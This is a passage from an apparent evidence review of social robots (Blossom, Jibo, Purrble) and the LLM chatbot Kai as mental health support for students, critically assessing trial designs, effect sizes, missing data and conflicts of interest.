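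Four women also took the robot home for six weeks. All four finished and found the system easy to use, but they all ran into faults, including lost data, interrupted speech and a robot that wouldn't connect. One said she mostly looked at the laptop while typing, so she wasn't sure whether she was interacting with Blossom or the website. A robot's body is unlikely to make much difference if the student isn't looking at it, and the researchers added speech input to a later version. The paper gives usability ratings for the home study but no symptom scores.

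A much larger USC trial began on 30 March 2026 and aims to recruit 140 anxious students for six weeks of CBT exercises at home, according to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026). It was still recruiting when USC last updated the record in May 2026, and should finish in August 2028. Decentrialz's *Personalized AI-Driven Models in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety* (2026) lists the US National Institute of Mental Health as a collaborator.

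All three groups in this trial get a robot. Without a group that uses the website alone, the trial won't show whether adding the robot helps, which the first Blossom trial also left open. In one group, the robot adapts to preferences that students state. In another, it uses machine learning to adapt to how they look and sound, and in the third it doesn't adapt. The trial record lists seven primary outcomes, so multiple testing will again be a concern. Only one measures symptoms, and the others include the number of words students speak, the length of sessions and an interview.

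### Results from models that students no longer use

No published student trial comparing a robot with a screen or paper appears to have used a language model from 2025 or 2026. The first Blossom trial used GPT-3.5, which was OpenAI's most advanced model when the trial began but had been out of date for years by the time the results appeared in 2026. The DART study used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The Pepper and NAO robots followed scripts.

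Robot research is slow for practical reasons. USC had 15 robots, which largely determined how many students could take part, and staff had to set one up for each person in the robot group. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot in the time it takes to run one such trial. More recently, Rasouli, Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at Waterloo presented *An LLM-Powered Robotic Coach to Support University Students' Mental Well-Being* at the robotics conference RO-MAN. Rasouli had earlier built the robot for public-speaking anxiety at Waterloo. The university's public record of the paper doesn't specify which LLM the coach uses.

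Newer models could resolve some of the complaints. They can process far more text at once, so developers can include examples of good sessions and notes from previous sessions. The chatbot might then follow up on what it had planned for "next time". Better speech recognition would let students look at the robot while they talk.

It's harder to predict how a better language model would change the difference between robot and chatbot. Students forgave Blossom for generic replies that annoyed chatbot users, so a model with fewer such replies might help the chatbot more and narrow the gap. But natural spoken conversation might make the robot feel more like company and widen the gap. Konijn and colleagues expect better language models to help both, and think the value of a body may depend on the person and the task. The safety checks would need testing again, because USC chose its moderator prompt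 by how well it worked with GPT-3.5, and a newer model may make different mistakes.

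## Robots that stay in a student's room

Apart from Blossom, the robots described so far were available only by appointment, so an anxious student couldn't use them at two in the morning. Other researchers have put robots in students' rooms for a week or more. One was a talking coach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and another was Purrble, a plush toy that cannot talk. Neither used a language model, so the release of a new model doesn't make these results out of date.

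### A coach in the dormitory

*Deploying a robotic positive psychology coach to improve college students' psychological well-being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch et al., 2022) tested a tabletop robot called Jibo in the campus rooms of MIT undergraduates. Jibo turns to face the person it is talking to. Besides leading positive psychology exercises, it could play music, report the weather and start a game, and it greeted students without waiting for a command. The researchers hoped these extras would build rapport and so make the exercises more effective, as rapport seems to do between patients and clinicians.

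The seven sessions took place once a day and lasted about five minutes each. After an introduction to positive psychology, students picked five of their own strengths and planned a new way to use one. In the fourth session they wrote down three things that had gone well that day and why. Their next tasks were to write to someone they had never properly thanked and to savour a small experience they would normally rush through. The last session reviewed the others.

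Jibo followed a script and used simple rules to sort students' answers into types such as yes or no, positive or negative. If a student said that the day was going badly, Jibo might reply, "Oh, sorry to hear that. I'm sure things will get better soon." That reply is adequate for a student having a dull day but poor for one who has just lost a friend, and Jibo's rules could not distinguish these cases.

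Of the 42 students who signed up, 35 completed the study. They took 12 days on average to finish the seven sessions, though one took 45. Psychological well-being rose from 21.3 to 26.0 out of 42 (d = 2.23), mood from 6.8 to 7.6 out of 10 (d = 0.53), and readiness to make changes to improve their well-being from 7.2 to 8.1 out of 10 (d = 0.68).

The study had no comparison group. Jeong and colleagues point out that students' well-being usually falls over a semester, which makes a rise more impressive. That is fair, but the rise is suspiciously large. The well-being questionnaire covers things like purpose in life and self-acceptance, which are unlikely to change much after 35 minutes of exercises. Yet measured in standard deviations, well-being improved about four times as much as mood. Students had just spent a week or two hearing a robot explain strengths and gratitude, so some may have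 learned which answers indicate high well-being.

### Did rapport or personality matter?

Students rated their working alliance with Jibo at 3.4 out of 5. Those who rated it higher became more ready to change (r = 0.41), but their well-being and mood improved no more than other students' did. Jeong and colleagues tested 12 correlations of this kind, and none would remain statistically significant after the simplest correction for multiple testing. In the paper's summary, they nevertheless credit the alliance with making the sessions more effective, which their results do not support. They suspect the study was too short for such an effect to appear.

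The personality results are no firmer. The researchers divided the students into 14 who were calmer and more conscientious and 21 who were more neurotic and less conscientious. Well-being improved in both groups, while mood and readiness to change improved significantly only in the calmer group. But the amount of improvement did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the three measures. The calmer students also started in a worse mood (6.0 against 7.3), which gave them more room to improve.

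Agreeable students reported a stronger alliance with the robot and rated the exercises more highly, but they benefited no more than other students. Jeong and colleagues think these students rated more generously. If so, a university that judges a robot by satisfaction surveys will partly measure how agreeable its students are.

The researchers also looked for signs in students' faces, voices and posture that the sessions were working. They report, for example, that students with more relaxed voices improved more. Many of the correlations they found are tiny. With 35 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant, but they mark one of 0.07 as significant. The researchers probably treated many recordings of the same student as recordings of different people.

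### Living with Jibo

Almost everyone liked Jibo's character. One student said that students sometimes just need someone to talk to, and that it was nice to have a robot that didn't judge. Many wanted longer, deeper sessions.

Sharing a bedroom with the robot was harder. Half of the 34 students interviewed complained about the way it moved or paid attention to them. It turned to face people who weren't interacting with it, and it woke many students up. Its sleep mode wasn't enough for many of them. Twenty-eight students complained about technical problems, mostly delays caused by slow dormitory Wi-Fi. Some roommates and guests worried that it was watching them.

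*A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison that the earlier dormitory study lacked, testing three versions of a robot with 70 people over eight weeks. The first had only the skills of an assistant such as a smart speaker. The second also taught positive psychology exercises like a coach, and the third taught the same exercises like a supportive friend. The friendly version did best on alliance, well-being and readiness to change.

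The coach and the friend offered the same exercises, so the robot's manner seems to have made a difference. However, the participants were not specifically students. According to Jeong's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing*, the robots were placed in homes across the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people may have valued company more than usual.

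### A toy with a heartbeat

*A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support* describes Purrble as a small furry creature with no screen, artificial intelligence or internet connection. Touch sensors and a motion sensor detect how someone is handling it, and a motor vibrates like a heartbeat. When Purrble wakes, the heartbeat is fast, as if the creature were frightened. Stroking and hugging gradually slow it, usually within a minute, until it becomes a steady purr. Shaking the toy or pressing its ears speeds it up again. Purrble also sighs, coos and grunts.

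The design draws on the psychologist James Gross's account of how emotions develop. Take a student who receives a curt email from her tutor. She fixes her attention on it, interprets it as a sign that she is failing, and feels her heart race. She could intervene at any of these points. Cognitive reappraisal, which the Cambridge robot encouraged, changes the interpretation. Purrble's designers aimed at the points before and after it:

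- **Attentional deployment** means directing attention towards or away from something. Soothing the toy gives the student something other than the email to attend to.
- **Response modulation** means changing an emotional response that has already begun. Stroking something soft with a slowing heartbeat is meant to calm her body.

The designers also hoped that a student who calmed down this way many times might come to believe that she could control her emotions, and might rely less on habits such as rumination.

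Purrble began as a toy for children. *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* describes a planned randomised trial with 134 children aged 8 to 10. In a later pilot study, *Introducing a Smart Toy in Eating Disorder Treatment*, patients described picking Purrble up once anxiety had started, although some needed a more active distraction when very distressed.

### Seven weeks with anxious Oxford students

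The first test with university students was an open trial, in which everyone received the toy. Williams, Freed and colleagues (2023), in *Feasibility, Perceived Impact, and Acceptability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, gave a Purrble to 78 Oxford students who scored at least 10 on the GAD-7. The students kept it for seven weeks of term and could use it as much as they liked. Their average starting score was 16.1, in the severe range.

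By the end of the study, anxiety had fallen by an estimated 5.4 points (d = 0.96, based on the spread of the changes). Students also had less difficulty regulating their emotions (d = 0.69) and believed more strongly that they could control them (d = 0.56). Only 52 of the 78 completed the final survey. Of these, 32 said Purrble had helped their mental health and 5 disagreed. None reported harm, but the researchers could not ask the students who had left.

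Williams and colleagues suggest that anxiety may have fallen because exams were over by the end of term. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall, because anxiety had already dropped by 4.2 of the 5.4 points at the midpoint survey. Regression to the mean, which they also mention, fits the timing better, because it appears as soon as researchers measure people again.

The selection also made regression to the mean more likely. With only 80 toys for 142 eligible students, the researchers gave priority to those with severe anxiety and to men and non-binary students. If the average Oxford student scored 7 and scores two months apart correlated at 0.7, regression alone would lower this group's average by about 2.7 points, or half of the observed fall. The average and the correlation are assumptions, but the estimate shows how much a control group might have changed the result.

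Students who reported being more engaged with Purrble at the midpoint did not have significantly larger improvements in anxiety. This slightly weakens the case that using Purrble reduces anxiety, although people may use it most when they feel worst, which would hide a benefit.

Of 109 written survey responses, 66 described using Purrble for anxiety or stress, and 27 described it as part of a bedtime routine. Some students stroked it to ground themselves when they felt detached from their surroundings. One said that looking after it felt parental and got them "out of my own head for a minute".

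In 15 responses, students said that Purrble didn't help when they were too distressed, either because it was only a toy or because they couldn't bring themselves to reach for it. Students reported anxiety caused by Purrble itself in 21 responses, almost a fifth of the total, although Williams and colleagues attribute it to "a few students". The heartbeat and noises could be too much for someone who was already overstimulated. The paper gives no count of adverse events.

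### Two student trials without published results

Researchers at King's College London registered two controlled trials with students. One, *Randomised Control Trial of an Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Strategies* (NCT05376735), was due to start in May 2022 with 100 students. It was to compare a waitlist with Purrble and a single teaching session on managing emotions. The researchers last updated the record that month, and its status is now "unknown".

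The second trial, King's College London's *Intervention Package to Promote Emotion Regulation Strategies in University Students* (NCT05701670), enrolled 191 participants and finished in August 2023. Participants had to be Oxford students aged 18 to 30 with GAD-7 scores of at least 10. With two equal groups, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in anxiety.

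No results from either trial could be found as of December 2026. This is a serious gap, because the completed trial is the most direct test of Purrble with anxious students. Trials go unpublished for many reasons, but those with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the available evidence may make Purrble look better than it is. Even a good result would leave some doubt about whether the toy itself helped, because the treated students also received the half-hour teaching session.

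### A randomised trial with LGBTQ+ young people

The strongest evidence for Purrble comes from young people at much higher risk. For *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Williams, Rhodes and colleagues recruited people in Britain aged 16 to 25 who had thought about self-harm, or had harmed themselves, in the past month. Participants' average age was about 20. The researchers set no upper limit on severity, and the average PHQ-9 score, about 15, would have excluded someone from the Blossom trial.

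Every participant first made a safety plan in a video call with a researcher trained in suicide prevention. A safety plan lists a person's warning signs, things that help them cope, people they can turn to and phone numbers for crisis services. After three weeks of baseline surveys, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive a Purrble straight away or at the end of the trial. The analysis included 76 people in the Purrble group and 77 with only a safety plan, although the main statistical models seem to use about 139 people with complete data.

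The researchers compared average scores in weeks 1–3 with those in weeks 11–13, when the Purrble group had owned the toy for about two months. The adjusted differences account for starting score, age and gender identity.

| Outcome | Purrble and safety plan | Safety plan only | Adjusted difference (95% margin of error) | Reliably improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty regulating emotions (8 to 40) | 27.9 → 25.3 | 28.4 → 28.6 | −3.04 (−4.92 to −1.16) | 29% vs 14% |
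| Depression (PHQ-9) | 15.4 → 13.4 | 14.7 → 15.2 | −2.60 (−4.02 to −1.19) | 32% vs 9% |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 13.8 → 12.0 | 13.7 → 13.2 | −1.35 (−2.66 to −0.04) | 29% vs 17% |

The difference of 3.04 points in emotion regulation, the main outcome, is about 0.64 standard deviations using the spread of scores at the start, or 0.42 using the wider spread at the end. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues call the effect medium to large, but small to medium would be just as defensible. It is still a good result for a toy that cost about £25 wholesale and came with no instructions.

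The statistical evidence was clearest for depression. However, the average benefit was 2.6 points, about half the usual 5-point threshold for a meaningful change, and the Purrble group still had moderate depression at the end.

The evidence on anxiety is weaker, since the margin of error around the effect almost reaches zero, which would mean no effect. Digital Youth's *Purrble research published in Nature Medicine* (2026), a notice from the research programme behind the trial, says Purrble users were "twice as likely" to see their anxiety improve. That seems to be a misreading of an odds ratio of 2.01. Anxiety improved in 29% of Purrble users and 17% of the comparison group, which makes improvement 1.7 times as likely, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

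Purrble had no significant effect on self-harm. The researchers asked about thoughts of self-harm, suicidal thoughts and acts of self-harm, and compared the groups' answers in week 12. They had chosen the size of the trial to detect an effect on emotion regulation, so it could easily have missed an effect on self-harm. But a university has no basis for giving out Purrbles to prevent self-harm, even though this trial recruited people at risk of it.

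The trial also tested one part of the theory, that Purrble works by redirecting attention. Users' scores for shifting attention and distracting themselves did not change significantly compared with the other group, and neither did hope or loneliness. Perhaps the benefit came from the physical soothing, which the researchers did not measure, or the questionnaire missed the brief moments when people used the toy. The researchers plan to report separately on whether people who used it more also benefited more.

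### Less benefit for transgender participants

Half the participants were transgender or gender diverse, and their results differed greatly from those of cisgender participants, which can't be seen in the averages. Purrble reduced difficulty with emotion regulation by 5.0 points among cisgender participants. The estimated reduction among transgender and gender-diverse participants was 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. For anxiety, the estimated reduction was 2.8 points in the cisgender group and zero in the transgender and gender-diverse group.

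The researchers added this comparison after publishing their plan but before analysing any data. The differences between the groups were significant at first (p = 0.038 and 0.031) but not after correction for multiple tests (both p = 0.057). The trial had too few people in each group to confirm these differences or rule them out, so the average benefit may not apply to transgender students.

One clue is that both groups felt equally engaged with Purrble at first, but transgender participants lost interest faster. The reason is unknown. None of the young advisers who helped design the trial was transgender, which the researchers name as a limitation.

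### Safety calls and guilt

Purrble cannot recognise a crisis or call anyone, so the researchers had to do both. Participants completed a survey every week and rated their mood before and after it. They received a phone call if they reported self-harm or suicidal thoughts in the past week and their mood dropped during the survey. It is unclear from the paper whether either sign alone was enough. The callers were trained in suicide prevention but were not licensed clinicians. They asked about current risk, updated the safety plan if necessary and encouraged people to seek professional help.

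Each survey stayed open for three days. The researchers checked the answers within 24 hours after it closed and phoned the next afternoon, so someone who reported self-harm on the first day could wait about five days for a call. Every survey ended with helpline numbers, which offered some support during that wait. If the researchers could not reach a participant for four days, they would contact a trusted adult the participant had named in advance.

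The team made 21 of these calls and never had to use the trusted contact. Three participants had adverse events that required a response, one in the Purrble group and two in the other group. These participants blamed events in their lives outside the trial, and the callers found no immediate risk of self-harm or suicide. No serious adverse events occurred. Reliable worsening was slightly less common with Purrble on all three symptom measures (9–11% vs. 13–14%), but these differences could be due to chance.

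Some Purrble users told the researchers they felt guilty about not using it. The researchers assured them there was no right way to use it and suggested switching it off. In the Oxford trial, students had felt guilty about waking the toy and so "upsetting" it.

This guilt follows from the design. Purrble's makers present it as a vulnerable creature because they want people to feel responsible for it and keep coming back. Caring for something else was what helped many students. But depression often makes people feel guilty already, and a neglected toy could give them one more thing to feel bad about. The makers could easily add a note to the box saying that Purrble is fine when switched off.

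### What an ordinary soft toy might have done

The comparison group received only the safety plan, so the trial can't show whether Purrble's heartbeat matters. An ordinary teddy bear, or the pleasure of getting a present in the post, might have helped just as much. Everyone knew which group they were in. The advertisements showed pictures of Purrble, so people who like soft toys were more likely to sign up, and half of those who did had to wait for theirs.

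Expectation alone could produce a change of this size. PHQ-9 scores in the Purrble group improved by about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the improvement in Hosono and colleagues' digital placebo groups. But some of the improvement in those placebo groups may have been natural recovery, and the safety-plan group in this trial hardly recovered. The researchers did not measure participants' expectations. They pointed out that they had never described Purrble as a treatment, but people who join a mental health trial and receive a robot could still assume it is meant to help them.

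Williams, Rhodes and colleagues say that a convincing placebo for the Purrble would be hard to make because the toy's softness, heartbeat and responses work together. Researchers could still learn from two partial versions. A Purrble with its electronics removed would test whether people need more than something soft to hold, and one that purred however it was handled would test whether they need to feel that they have calmed it. If either version worked as well as the complete Purrble, universities could buy a simpler toy.

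Independent researchers should run that trial. Petr Slovák, the senior researcher on both the Oxford and *Nature Medicine* trials, helped develop Purrble and, until December 2024, was a paid adviser to the organisation that owns the brand. He has no financial stake in it, and neither the owner nor the manufacturer had access to the data.

### How far the results apply to other students

The participants in the 2026 trial were about the age of university students, but the researchers do not report how many were at university. All were LGBTQ+, all had recent thoughts or acts of self-harm, and most had substantial depression. Purrble would probably do less for students with mild symptoms. Heterosexual students with similar levels of distress might benefit as much as the cisgender participants did, since sexual orientation should not affect how someone responds to the toy's heartbeat, but nobody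 has published a controlled trial with them.

The researchers showed that they could include young people at risk of self-harm, whom other student studies tend to exclude, if they made safety plans first and checked on them every week. A university that sent Purrbles to students on its counselling waiting list without these safeguards would be offering something this trial did not test.

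## Support chatbots in trials with students

Trials of support chatbots can be much larger than robot studies because students can use their own phones and don't each need a robot. In the largest chatbot trial with students so far, held in Israel in 2025, psychologists at Reichman University compared an LLM chatbot called Kai with face-to-face group therapy and a waitlist.

The trial has produced two reports, and counting them as two positive trials would count the same students twice. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) gave the main results for 995 students. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, July 2026) examined which students benefited most, among 977 students. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational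 agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of student trials, treats both reports as one study.

### Twelve weeks with Kai

The researchers recruited students through social media, advertisements and university mailing lists, and participants received academic credit. Students qualified if they scored at least 3 out of 6 for either anxiety or depression on a four-question screening test. The researchers excluded anyone who was psychotic, acutely suicidal, already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Participants had mild symptoms on average, and about three in ten scored 10 or more on the GAD-7.

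Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It is a support chatbot because it is built on a clinical programme, although it is listed as an "AI companion" in the trial's public record. It first asks about a student's mood, difficulties and preferences, then creates a plan of exercises from CBT, mindfulness and related approaches. In the morning it sends encouragement and helps the student set an intention for the day, and in the evening it asks how the day went. Students can also message it about anything at any hour, and its replies draw on earlier conversations. Clinicians review messages that its software flags as risky. The researchers encouraged students to use it at least three times a week.

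The therapy groups met for 90 minutes a week over the same 12 weeks. A licensed clinical psychologist led each group of about 20 students through similar exercises and left time for them to share experiences. Students on the waitlist received nothing until after a follow-up three months later, so the follow-up also had an untreated comparison group.

| Average score: start → 12 weeks → follow-up | Kai | Group therapy | Waitlist |
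|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 7.22 → 6.31 → 6.18 | 7.47 → 8.65 → 8.53 | 7.50 → 8.66 → 8.78 |
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 7.64 → 6.72 → 6.52 | 8.15 → 7.88 → 8.04 | 7.91 → 8.90 → 8.75 |
| Trauma symptoms (four questions) | 4.25 → 3.51 → 3.41 | 4.39 → 3.81 → 3.67 | 4.57 → 4.04 → 3.99 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | 54.9 → 61.4 → 61.0 | 52.4 → 53.1 → 53.0 | 53.0 → 50.4 → 49.3 |

These figures are from July. The April results are very similar, with anxiety differing by 2.17 points between Kai and group therapy and by 2.15 points between Kai and the waitlist.

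### More than half of the anxiety difference came from the other groups

Anxiety fell by 0.91 points among Kai users and rose by 1.16 points among waitlisted students, a difference of about 2.1 points, or 0.43 standard deviations of the starting scores. About 56% of that difference came from the waitlisted students getting worse. Worsening accounts for almost the same share of the difference between Kai and group therapy, where anxiety rose by 1.18 points.

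The difference between the groups is still a fair estimate of Kai's effect. If students' anxiety would otherwise have risen over the summer, keeping it steady was a benefit. But this doesn't mean that anxiety would drop by two points among students at another university. The gap might be much smaller there if students on the waitlist stayed the same or recovered.

Kai users improved only slightly. Their GAD-7 anxiety scores fell by 0.91 points, and moving just one of the seven answers down one step, for example from "more than half the days" to "several days", lowers the score by a full point. Their depression scores improved by 0.19 standard deviations, while those of non-patients in Hosono and colleagues' digital placebo groups improved by 0.30. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in the trial, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether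 students felt less depressed or anxious, even though their scores had improved.

*Therapy at your fingertips*, a press release from Reichman University, states that about 58% of Kai users who started with clinical levels of anxiety moved into the healthy range. In the July report, 52 of 92 such students (57%) had dropped below 10 on the GAD-7 after 12 weeks, compared with 10 of 96 in group therapy and 8 of 110 on the waitlist. The difference is large, but a student can cross this threshold by going from 10 to 9. The July report also doesn't give the number of Kai users who started below 10 and rose to 10 or higher. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects, but this doesn't show how many students got moderately worse.

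On depression, the Kai group did 1.9 points better than the waitlist group, and again about half of that difference came from the waitlist group getting worse. Kai's 0.65-point advantage over group therapy did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Shoshani and colleagues had set because they were testing five outcomes (p = 0.046 against a threshold of 0.01), although The Washington Times reported that Kai did better than group therapy.

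The evidence that Kai helps is stronger for well-being than for symptoms. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kai users gained 6.5 points while the waitlist group lost 2.6, so most of the difference came from gains among Kai users. The difference remained three months later. Kai's exercises cover gratitude and personal strengths as well as worry, which may be why well-being improved more than symptoms did. However, the students knew which group they were in and reported all outcomes themselves.

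### A bad summer in Israel

Shoshani attributes the rising anxiety to the national situation. She told Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, that the study took place during "a prolonged period of national stress and regional instability". The war in Gaza continued throughout the 12-week programme. From 13 to 24 June 2025 Israel was also at war with Iran, and Iranian missiles struck Israeli cities.

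The records disagree about when students filled in the questionnaires, which affects how much of this their answers reflect. The April report gives 1 April 2025 as the start of the trial, and the July report gives 10 April as the start of data collection. But ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), the entry in a public register of trials, gives 10 May for the first enrolment. A student who started on 10 April would have finished around 3 July, and the two weeks that the GAD-7 covers would have included several days of the war with Iran. A student who started on 10 May would have finished in early August, more than five weeks after the ceasefire.

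Two results suggest that war wasn't the whole explanation. Anxiety in both comparison groups was still high at the follow-up three months later, and trauma symptoms fell slightly in all three groups. More than half of the waitlisted students who had started above the cut-off for trauma symptoms were below it after 12 weeks. The trauma questionnaire had only four questions and may have missed a lot, but it's odd that missile attacks would raise anxiety and not trauma symptoms.

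Waiting may itself do some harm. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* cites research in which people generally got worse on waitlists for therapy, but Huhn and colleagues' Swedish patients improved before their treatment began. Students in the Kai trial had volunteered hoping for support, so being told to wait may have disappointed them. Disappointment at waiting can't explain why students in the therapy groups, who did receive support, became just as anxious.

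### Why did group therapy do no better than waiting?

Students in group therapy ended up 1.25 points better on depression than students on the waitlist, and also did better on well-being. They attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, and 91% called the sessions helpful. The psychologists delivered more than 90% of the planned content.

In an HCPLive interview, *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani said that anxiety tends to spike late at night or before an exam, when a chatbot can help but a weekly group can't. She thinks students under prolonged stress may have needed more individual and continuous support. She said she would not describe the result as AI being "better than therapy". According to the July report, Kai adapted its exercises to each student, while the groups followed a shared agenda.

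Constant access is a reasonable explanation, but the trial can't separate its effect from those of other differences between Kai and the groups. Researchers could test it by making a chatbot available only at appointment times. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a trial with young adults that did this, so that the chatbot was no more available than the human therapists.

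Group size probably mattered too. If 20 students share 90 minutes equally, each gets four and a half minutes to speak, which leaves no time for teaching the exercises. A group this large is closer to a class than to what most people picture as therapy. Hearing 19 other students describe their wartime fears may also have kept students anxious, though nobody measured this.

The July analysis's margins of error for group therapy are also too narrow, because it treats the 324 students in the groups as separate cases and mentions no adjustment for the grouping. The trial had only about 16 groups. Students in the same group share a psychologist and influence one another, so one bad-tempered or frightened group can lower 20 scores at once.

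The trial supports only the conclusion that Kai did better for anxiety than large weekly groups during one stressful period. A comparison with individual counselling would be more useful to universities. The team registered a second experiment comparing Kai with weekly individual sessions at the university's counselling service, but the register lists no results.

### Missing students, late registration and a company connection

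The two reports differ by 18 on how many students were randomised, and neither number is obviously wrong. The April report says that the researchers randomised 995 students and analysed them by intention to treat, which means analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to. The July report says that the researchers assessed 1,032 people, excluded 55 and randomised the remaining 977. The 977 may be the students who completed the questionnaires at 12 weeks, but the July report doesn't explain the difference.

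Missing answers could affect these results a lot. The July report gives the same number of students at 12 weeks as at the start, although 39% of Kai users had stopped using it by the last week. Either almost everyone filled in the second questionnaire, which is possible when students earn credit for it, or the researchers estimated the missing scores. The report doesn't describe a method for estimating them. Intention to treat doesn't show which happened, because it determines whom to include in the analysis but not how to handle missing scores.

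By the three-month follow-up, only 629 of the 977 students were still responding. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* notes that the losses were about equal in the three groups, at around 35% in each. This is reassuring, but the results could still be misleading if students left each group for different reasons. Kai users may have left because they lost interest in it, while students on the waitlist may have stopped replying because they had recovered.

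The July report describes the trial as pre-registered, but ISRCTN received the registration on 7 May 2025 and published it on 12 May, about a month after the report says data collection began. The record isn't marked as prospective either. Registration protects against choosing favourable outcomes only if it happens before researchers can see any data. The researchers would have had no final scores four or five weeks into a 12-week programme, so the delay is a weakness but not a serious one.

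The ISRCTN record lists six primary outcomes, including the use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs, which the researchers predicted Kai would reduce. Neither report includes substance use among its five main outcomes. An earlier version of the record gives a target of 1,148 participants. The trial recruited 995, which is still ample for detecting effects of this size.

The register describes the study as "self-funded without external financial support", but that does not make it independent. HCPLive identifies Shoshani, who led the trial, as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot, and the university's press release says that the researchers worked in collaboration with Kai.ai. As precautions, an assistant with no connection to the company handled the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which group was which. Still, a repeat of the trial by people with no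 stake in Kai would be more useful than a third report on the same students.

### Lonely students wrote twice as much

The July report's main question was whether Kai helps some students more than others. It helped lonely students most. Kai users' anxiety improved more than that of the other students in the trial, by 2.9 points among those high in loneliness and 1.1 points among those low in it. For depression, the differences were 2.1 and 1.2 points. Anxiety also improved more among students who felt they had little support from others, worried about rejection, or kept their distance in close relationships, but these differences were smaller.

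The 51 loneliest students also wrote about twice as much to Kai as the 71 least lonely, averaging 2,490 words a week against 1,217. The July report gives times of 124 and 61 minutes a week, but all its time figures equal the word counts divided by 20, so they seem to be estimates based on typing speed and add no new information.

Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students improved more because they used Kai more. In their statistical model, the number of messages fully accounted for the link between students' social difficulties and their improvement in anxiety. They caution that they added this analysis afterwards and had not registered it. A more serious problem is that nobody assigned students to write more or less. Students who find Kai helpful will keep writing and the others will stop, so heavy use could be a result of feeling better.

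The same difficulty affects the April report's finding that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more. Students rated Kai about as warm and competent as group members rated their psychologists. But according to the register, students were due to give these ratings at the end of the programme, when they would already know whether they felt better.

In the therapy groups too, lonelier students did better on anxiety. Since these groups did no better than the waitlist on average, lonely students on the waitlist may have fared especially badly, which would make any kind of company look good by comparison. Publishing each group's change separately for lonely and less lonely students, in numbers as well as charts, would help settle this.

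The trial measured loneliness only at the start, so it can't show whether Kai made anyone less lonely. Hider Shaaban, a clinical psychologist in Philadelphia, told The Washington Times that students could use such a tool as a crutch to avoid human contact. The July report treats this as a serious concern and states that Kai's prompts and exercises were meant to draw students' attention to the people around them. According to Dolan, Kai users also became less likely to say that they would seek traditional therapy. The researchers had predicted this change, which might free up appointments for others or delay care for students who need more than a chatbot.

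### What the pooled trials add

Shao and colleagues searched for student chatbot trials up to August 2026, screened 3,294 records and included 23 studies. Very few of these reported comparable scores for two groups at the end of treatment. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations in three comparisons (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.56) and anxiety by 0.44 in four (0.27 to 0.60). The anxiety reduction is roughly two points on the GAD-7, which has a standard deviation of about 5.

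Both of these figures include the Kai trial, so they are not independent support for its result. Kai contributes 664 students to the comparison with a waitlist, and two of the other three trials are pilots. The pilots tested MISHA, a rule-based Swiss stress-management coach, and Tess, a scripted chatbot in Argentina. The pooled estimates must therefore depend heavily on Kai's data, including the unexplained rise in anxiety among students on its waitlist.

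The trials also compared the chatbots with waiting or reading material, which are easy to outperform. Tess's anxiety figures come only from students who stayed until week eight, and Shao and colleagues judged those figures to be at high risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low for both outcomes.

Several well-known trials are missing from the averages for technical reasons. The American trial of Woebot against an e-book and the trials of XiaoE and XiaoNan, two Chinese chatbots based on CBT, didn't report their results in a form that Shao and colleagues could combine with the others. Leaving them out avoids mixing results that aren't comparable, but the pooled figures then describe a small and somewhat accidental selection of the research.

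A harder test is to compare a therapeutic chatbot with another chatbot. Two British trials compared MYLO, a rule-based program that asks questions to help students think through a problem, with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly rephrases a person's statements as questions. MYLO did no better than ELIZA, and the pooled estimates slightly favour ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

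Those estimates are so uncertain that they rule out very little. For depression, the margin of error runs from 0.58 in MYLO's favour to 0.91 in ELIZA's, partly because the method Shao and colleagues used widens it greatly when there are only two trials. Both programs predate LLMs, and MYLO's trials appeared in 2014 and 2018, so they don't show whether Kai would beat ordinary ChatGPT. They do give a reason to test this, because if typing out a problem to something that responds provides most of the benefit, the therapeutic content may matter less than its designers think.

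### Small trials from 2025 and 2026

A Japanese trial from 2025 comes closest to testing this with newer technology. Its chatbot combined generated replies with rules from the Unified Protocol, a form of CBT for several emotional disorders. The trial compared it with a waitlist and with a chat that didn't use the protocol. Shao and colleagues used the waitlist comparison, in which the chatbot did better. The Japanese researchers attribute its effect on anxiety to students expressing more negative emotion. Similarly, students who talked to the Cambridge robot became more negative in what they said during sessions that left them feeling better.

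Other recent results are weaker. In the Blossom study, students who used the text chatbot showed no significant improvement in general distress over two weeks. The GenAI-DBT pilot also found no significant difference in reported mood between its mindfulness platform and a general chatbot.

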